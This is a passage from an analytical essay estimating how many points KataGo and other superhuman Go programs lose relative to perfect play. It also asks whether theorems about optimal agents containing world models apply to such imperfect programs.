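In the April 2026 event that xela discussed, professionals played an AI program that gave them three to six handicap stones. They had only five minutes each, plus three 30-second overtime periods.

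| Handicap | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stones | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 stones | 1 | 1 |
| 5 stones | 3 | 1 |
| 6 stones | 2 | 2 |

Seven games are too few to establish a fair handicap, and xela did not catch the players' names. But two human losses with five stones, an advantage of more than 50 points, suggest that how well humans do against programs depends greatly on the time available. Shin's five hours per game probably mattered a good deal.

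### Why a perfect player may be bad at handicap games

A perfect player would not necessarily be the best at giving handicaps, although the three-stone saying assumes it would. In a handicap game, White would lose to a perfect opponent from the starting position, so all of White's moves have the same value. A player that is perfect only in the win-or-loss sense therefore has no reason to prefer a difficult move to a pointless one.

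AlphaZero-style programs have a similar problem. Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the early work on KataGo, notes in a blog post that they play extremely badly when they are far behind and every move seems to lose. KataGo copes better because it also tries to improve its score.

Maximising the score also helps a perfect player, but it is not the same as setting traps. A participant in another forum discussion, *How much stronger can AI be?*, imagines a perfect player giving a human five stones. The perfect player would settle for a smaller territory in the opening, because a perfect opponent could stop it from getting more. When the human made mistakes later, it might be too late to catch up. A program built for handicap games would try for the larger territory from the start, reasonably assuming that the human will make mistakes.

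KataGo's handicap mode works partly by choosing moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer, even if a perfect opponent could refute them. Morse explains that the developers trained it on games in which one copy searched much more than the other, and the copy with more search learned to play such moves. The effect is clearer in chess, where grandmasters used to beat ordinary engines fairly easily when the engines started without a knight, but a version of Leela trained for such games now beats many grandmasters.

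A program in this mode might therefore be able to give Shin more stones than a perfect player could. Handicap results measure how well the stronger player, starting from a losing position, exploits the weaker player's mistakes, and only indirectly how many mistakes the stronger player makes.

### What KataGo plays on small boards

Researchers can get closer to perfect play on small boards. Erik van der Werf solved 5×5 Go in 2002, and Black wins the whole board by starting in the centre. No one has proved the result on somewhat larger boards, but KataGo's developers have published very large books of opening analysis for them.

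To build a book, KataGo searches a position and adds the move it rates best. The developers then ban that move and make KataGo search again for the next best one, repeating this over many thousands of positions. KataGo therefore searches more deeply into moves that an ordinary search would quickly discard. The table gives the fair komi under rules that count both stones and territory.

| Board | Apparent fair komi | What happened as the book grew |
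|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 9 | Main lines hardly changed while the book became 50 times larger |
| 8×8 | 10 | The verdict on several important opening lines changed |
| 9×9 | 7 | The verdict on some lines was still changing in February 2026 |

The 7×7 results are about the strongest evidence of perfect play possible without a proof. The developers also forced KataGo to examine moves that earlier human analysts had recommended, and none was better than its own main lines. KataGo found many improvements of one or two points on the human solutions. The developers think a program that followed the book and then searched deeply might be close to unbeatable, although the book almost certainly contains some mistakes.

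On 8×8, one line looked like a draw after millions of visits but proved to be a loss when KataGo searched it more deeply. A normal game allows far less search, so KataGo can misjudge who is winning even on a board with 64 points, although trained opponents have not managed a ring attack there.

The 9×9 board is harder still. KataGo's usual network was among the strongest players on that board, but its analysis was too unreliable for the book. The developers trained it on 9×9 games for about three months, using a few home graphics cards. The new network was far stronger, so the usual one must have been making many mistakes. Even the new network's evaluations leave the result unclear after some second moves. The February 2026 update made the books about 70% larger and changed some lines from draws to wins or losses, or the reverse.

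Results on 9×9 don't directly measure how many points KataGo loses on 19×19, because it trained mainly for the larger board and a single point can decide a 9×9 game. But a full-sized board has more than four times as many intersections, so it would be surprising if KataGo played close to perfectly there.

### Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron

Large boards also allow positions that rarely occur in self-play. One example is problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves huge groups racing to capture each other, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. People have spent years on it and written books about it without reaching a definitive solution.

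In 2019, KataGo was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, which was already superhuman, but KataGo and every earlier program misjudged the problem almost completely. KataGo's developers then gave it a week of special training on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the new training games started from the problem or from positions in its variations, and the rest were ordinary games. The developers didn't give KataGo the moves that human analysts preferred. They set komi to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, so that a one-point mistake could lose the game.

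KataGo found one of the strangest moves in the human solution only in the last few days. By the end, it handled most of the important tactics and suggested three new moves. In the best human line, Black wins by 3 points, but in KataGo's analysis, White wins by 1 or 2. If KataGo is right, the specialists' solution was wrong by 4 or 5 points.

The new network's estimates were still far off in some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

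This composed problem is not representative of normal play, but it shows that a superhuman program can badly misjudge a position that it handles better after a week of training. To exploit this, an opponent would have to steer an ordinary game into a similar position. Morse is confident that KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring attack. When Shin comments on his championship games, he sometimes points out KataGo recommendations that he believes are errors.

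### Newer networks and Elo differences

KataGo's networks are also still improving. If a newer network beats an older one on equal terms, the older one must be losing points that a perfect player would keep. The size of the improvement is harder to judge. In *Article*, on a computer chess forum, de Groot notes that KataGo's rating graph compares networks at equal numbers of visits. This favours large, slow networks, which manage fewer visits in the same time.

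A small difference in points on the board can also correspond to a large difference in Elo. A 2020 estimate for KataGo put the disadvantage of passing on the first move at about 430 Elo. If that pass also loses 13 points on the board, a gain of 100 Elo is worth only about 3 points at that level.

In the older forum discussion about the three-stone saying, a member called zermelo expected this ratio to keep rising near perfect play. He would call a player close to perfect if a perfect player couldn't give them a one-stone handicap, even though such a player could be more than 1,000 Elo points weaker. At the 2020 rate, 1,000 Elo would be about 30 points on the board, so his example applies only to players much more precise than that version of KataGo.

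### How many points from perfect play

KataGo certainly falls short of perfect play, since it misses winning moves in the endgames that Husna and Müller tested. Those mistakes alone would be consistent with an average loss of only a point or two per game.

Morse is fairly confident that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than 14 points, and somewhat less sure that the margin would be under about 7.5. He bases this on games between top programs. These games are usually very close, and he can hardly find a mistake in them. In one game, he thought KataGo had missed a clever move about fifty moves ahead, but its analysis showed that its search had already found the move and that it had chosen that line anyway.

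Close games between similar programs are weak evidence that they are near perfect play, as with draws between versions of Stockfish. A rough calculation from the three-stone saying gives a larger distance than those games suggest. If Shin is 32 to 35 points from perfect play, and KataGo is at least 13 points better than Shin, then KataGo is at most 19 to 22 points away. But the estimate of 32 to 35 points is a guess by players of an earlier generation. Shin may well be closer to perfect play than they were, which would put KataGo closer too. Points lost in one match-up also may not carry over to another.

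This evidence is consistent with a distance of 2 to about 20 points from perfect play, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. Twenty points is a little more than the advantage Shin received.

Morse's estimate assumes that the perfect player does not know which positions KataGo misjudges. An opponent who knew them could do much better. The ring attack, for example, captured large groups from earlier versions of KataGo. Neither the match in Seoul nor KataGo's games against itself puts an upper limit on how many points such an opponent could win.

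## Whether theorems about optimal agents apply at these distances

Several theorems about capable agents apply only if the agent is optimal, or falls short by at most a known amount, on every task in some range. Such an agent must then have a certain internal structure, such as a model of its surroundings. An upper limit on what a well-informed opponent could win from KataGo would be a bound of this kind. If superhuman programs don't satisfy the assumption, their strength is no reason to apply these theorems to them.

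### Selection theorems

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) named such results and proposed a programme for finding more of them. Roughly, a selection theorem states what kind of agent a process such as natural selection or machine learning will favour in a broad class of environments. For example, it might state that the agent will have goals of a certain form, or a model of the world. A selection theorem can also describe a property of the best strategies without mentioning the process, on the assumption that selection leads to those strategies.

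Wentworth's examples include the coherence theorems, which show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Another is the good regulator theorem of 1970. Its proof allows a controller that takes the same action whatever happens, so it establishes much less than the often-quoted summary, "every good controller of a system must contain a model of it". Wentworth acknowledges that the existing theorems have holes.

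In a review posted under *Selection Theorems*, a reader called DragonGod argued that the approach is powerful because the limit of an optimisation process is much easier to describe than any particular stage before it. Chess and Go programs have not reached that limit, so a theorem about them must allow for imperfect agents and specify how much imperfection it allows. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two such theorems.

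### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision. It observes some facts, chooses an action, and receives a utility that depends on the action and the state of the environment. The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, such as diseases and symptoms.

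They then change the environment. A local intervention alters one variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with set probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. The premise is that for every mixture of local interventions,

agent's expected utility ≥ best possible expected utility − δ

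If this holds, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model shows which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. It is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, the largest possible error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit the weakest causal links. The theorem covers almost all environments of this type, and the exceptions are finely tuned.

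Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. A doctor who decides well after every such change, without trial and error, must know how the diseases and symptoms are related. In their proof, they gradually change the mixture of interventions until the agent changes its decision. The mixtures at which the decision changes determine the probabilities in the causal model.

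The theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment, so it does not directly cover chess or Go, where every move changes the board. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem to sequences of decisions in 2025.

### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and change the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and an action in one state leads to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other.

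A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state, taking a certain action there, and landing in a certain next state. It can also be a choice between several sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The premise is that for every goal of depth n or less,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

Richens and colleagues prove that one can then estimate every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

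√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that an action has the desired effect half the time, so P = 0.5. The agent will try the action 100 times, and its first move commits it to one of two ways to succeed. Under the first option it succeeds if the effect occurs at most k times, and under the second if the effect occurs more than k times. When k is small, the second option is more likely to succeed. As k increases, an optimal agent switches to the first option at k = 50, so we can infer that P is about one half. An agent with a failure rate of 10% may choose the worse option only when the two are nearly equal, and here it also has to switch at exactly 50. An agent with a failure rate of 90% could switch anywhere from 43 to 57.

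Each attempt takes two steps, and the first move adds another, so these goals have a depth of 201. For a failure rate of 10%, the general formula gives

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (200 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.053

The estimate must therefore lie between about 0.45 and 0.55. The formula gives a wider range than the direct calculation because it has to hold for every probability and depth. The table shows how the guarantee weakens when P is still 0.5. An error of 0.5 or more would allow any estimate from 0 to 1.

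| Failure rate δ | Depth 21 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.050 |
| 99% | No information | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 100% | No information | No information | No information |

The theorem can apply even to an agent with a high failure rate, if the agent can pursue deep goals. But if the agent always fails at even one goal that a better agent could reach, δ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The proof requires somewhat less than the stated theorem, because it uses only a small family of either-or goals like the one above. It would still work if the agent always failed at some unrelated goal.

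The depth of the agent's goals matters too, because Richens and colleagues show that an agent concerned only with the next state can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They also caution that their theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan.

### What the premises mean in a game

To apply either theorem to a game, we have to treat the opponent as part of the environment. Equilibrium play may then not be optimal. In rock-paper-scissors, against someone who always throws rock, the equilibrium player wins a third of the games, while the best response, always throwing paper, wins all of them. If the goal is to win, the equilibrium player has a failure rate of two thirds, even though its exploitability is zero.

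Game programs also pursue only one goal, whereas the 2025 theorem requires many. KataGo, for example, is not given goals such as reaching a certain position a hundred times and losing a stone there exactly fifty times. The closest substitute is treating each opponent or starting position as a separate task. We can then match the possible premises with quantities researchers have measured.

| Premise | What would measure it | Whether anyone has measured it |
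|---|---|---|
| Small average loss in ordinary games | Match scores, ratings, draw rates | Yes, for the leading programs |
| Small loss against every opponent | Exploitability | Exactly in limit hold'em and small games; only lower bounds in no-limit hold'em, chess and Go |
| Small loss from every position | The largest loss in any position | Only in small games and simple endings |
| Small loss after every change to the environment | Loss in each altered version of the game | Apparently not |
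| Small failure rate for every goal up to some depth | Success at each goal, compared with the best possible | Apparently not for any superhuman game program |

We can infer little about the other rows from a good result in the first. If one kind of task makes up a share w of all tasks, an average failure rate of δ guarantees only that the failure rate on those tasks is at most δ/w. By David Wu's estimate, a Go program that lost every game with a large ring in real danger could still have an average failure rate below 0.1% in ordinary games.

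Leela, with 1,600 simulations, had an average error rate of 0.0004% in four-piece chess endings. But if it always plays the same move in a position it gets wrong, its failure rate in that position is 100%, and a perfect opponent will take advantage every time. With search, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece endings, so it satisfies the stronger premise there, at least for single moves.

Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em, meets the premise about every opponent. The 2022 version of KataGo falls far short of it. KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the ring adversary, whereas a perfect player alternating colours would have won at least half, so its failure rate relative to perfect play was at least 95% (1 − 0.027/0.5). The 2025 theorem could still give a useful estimate at that rate for deep enough goals, but only if KataGo did at least as well on all the other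 goals in the proof, and nobody has tested it on any of them.

Games are a better test of the theorems' premises than of their conclusions. AlphaZero-style programs receive the rules from their developers and use them in every search, so they contain a model of the game however badly they play. But they can be used to test whether an agent that beats every human also has a small loss across a range of tasks.

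### Why self-play need not provide the stronger bound

Proofs that self-play converges to optimal play assume conditions that practical training does not meet. One family of proofs, which includes the one for counterfactual regret minimization, requires regret to shrink against every alternative strategy, including those neither player has tried. Counterfactual regret minimization achieves this by updating decision points throughout the game, even those the player's current strategy avoids.

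Another family of theorems covers simple reinforcement learning methods that store a separate value for every move in every position. The proofs assume that the learner keeps trying every move in every position forever.

AlphaZero-style training satisfies neither condition, because its games mostly follow moves that both copies rate highly. Even at 200 positions per game, AlphaZero's 44 million chess training games contained fewer than 10¹⁰ positions. Chess has at least 10⁴⁰, so training directly covered at most one position in 10³⁰.

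The network has to generalise to positions it didn't see in training, and its playing strength shows that it usually does this well. But no proof guarantees that it always will, and the failures at Nim and against ring attacks show that it sometimes doesn't.

Even if a convergence proof applied, it would not cover every position, because zero exploitability requires correct play only in positions that an opponent can reach against the strategy. Cepheus's tiny exploitability, for example, does not limit how much the program might lose after an action that it never takes.

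In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, no bound below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. One reason to expect this is that small shortfalls multiply as goals get deeper. An agent that performs a step 99% as well as possible, and has to repeat it 230 times, succeeds about a tenth as often as an optimal agent (0.99²³⁰ ≈ 0.10). The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by fixing the maximum depth in advance, so whether an imperfect agent satisfies the theorem's premise depends on that depth.

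### Whether a weaker premise is enough

One reply is that nobody needs an agent to do well at everything. Richens and colleagues tested agents that fall short of this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and all of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers could still estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of up to depth 100, the mean error was 0.156 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.032 for those trained on 10,000.

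The experiment is encouraging but limited. The agents built an explicit model from their experience and planned with it, so the researchers were recovering a model they knew was there. A network that had learned only which moves to make would have been a harder test.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a theorem for agents that do well on average, treating each task as a bet between two outcomes. If one outcome has a probability of 75%, betting on the other cuts the chance of success from 75% to 25%, a loss of two thirds. An agent with an average loss of 1% can therefore bet wrongly at most 1.5% of the time on questions at least this clear. For goals with 10,000 attempts, the same average loss limits the average error in the transition probabilities to roughly 0.03.

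This comes much closer to what match results measure, but the average in that theorem gives equal weight to every state, action and outcome. Self-play results weight each position by how often it comes up, so even an excellent average in self-play does not satisfy the theorem's premise. Nayebi also proves results for agents that see only part of the state, and these allow any distribution of situations. We could use the distribution from self-play, but the conclusion would then cover only the distinctions that self-play tests. For example, if threatened rings never came up in training, a Go program could do well there without learning to tell them from safe ones.

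*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they cannot fully see, removing restrictions that would rule out poker. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below 50%. No estimate is possible beyond that point, because an agent that knows nothing can achieve at least half the best possible chance of success by tossing a coin between the two options in the either-or goals. The equilibrium player's failure rate of two thirds against constant rock is over this limit. For the earlier example with 100 attempts and a failure rate of 10%, the guaranteed error rises from 0.053 to about 0.079.

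Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. The agent still has to do well on every goal in that set, so doing well on average is not sufficient.

Lu and colleagues go furthest in giving up general guarantees. They test the agent on one transition at a time and certify only those where its choices are consistent with a low failure rate. For a certified transition, the error is at most

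1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

Here n is the number of attempts. With n = 100 and P = 0.5, the limit is 0.037 for a failure rate of 10% and 0.008 for 1%. In a maze with 625 cells, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were placed at certified transitions. It often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification.

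Certifying a transition, however, requires knowing its true probability or having a good estimate of it. Chess has a similar restriction, because tablebases can certify an engine's moves only in simple endings.

A local guarantee also has to cover the situations that the agent will meet. Nothing in the maze tried to push the agent away from the transitions it knew, but in a game the opponent chooses half the moves. The weak solution of checkers covers few positions, but it has an answer to every legal reply, so no opponent can force it into a position it doesn't cover. KataGo's self-play games don't cover every reply, and an amateur who knows the ring attack can lead the program into positions outside them. A guarantee restricted to common positions may be enough for someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games, but against an opponent looking for a weakness, it would have to cover every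 position that the opponent can reach.
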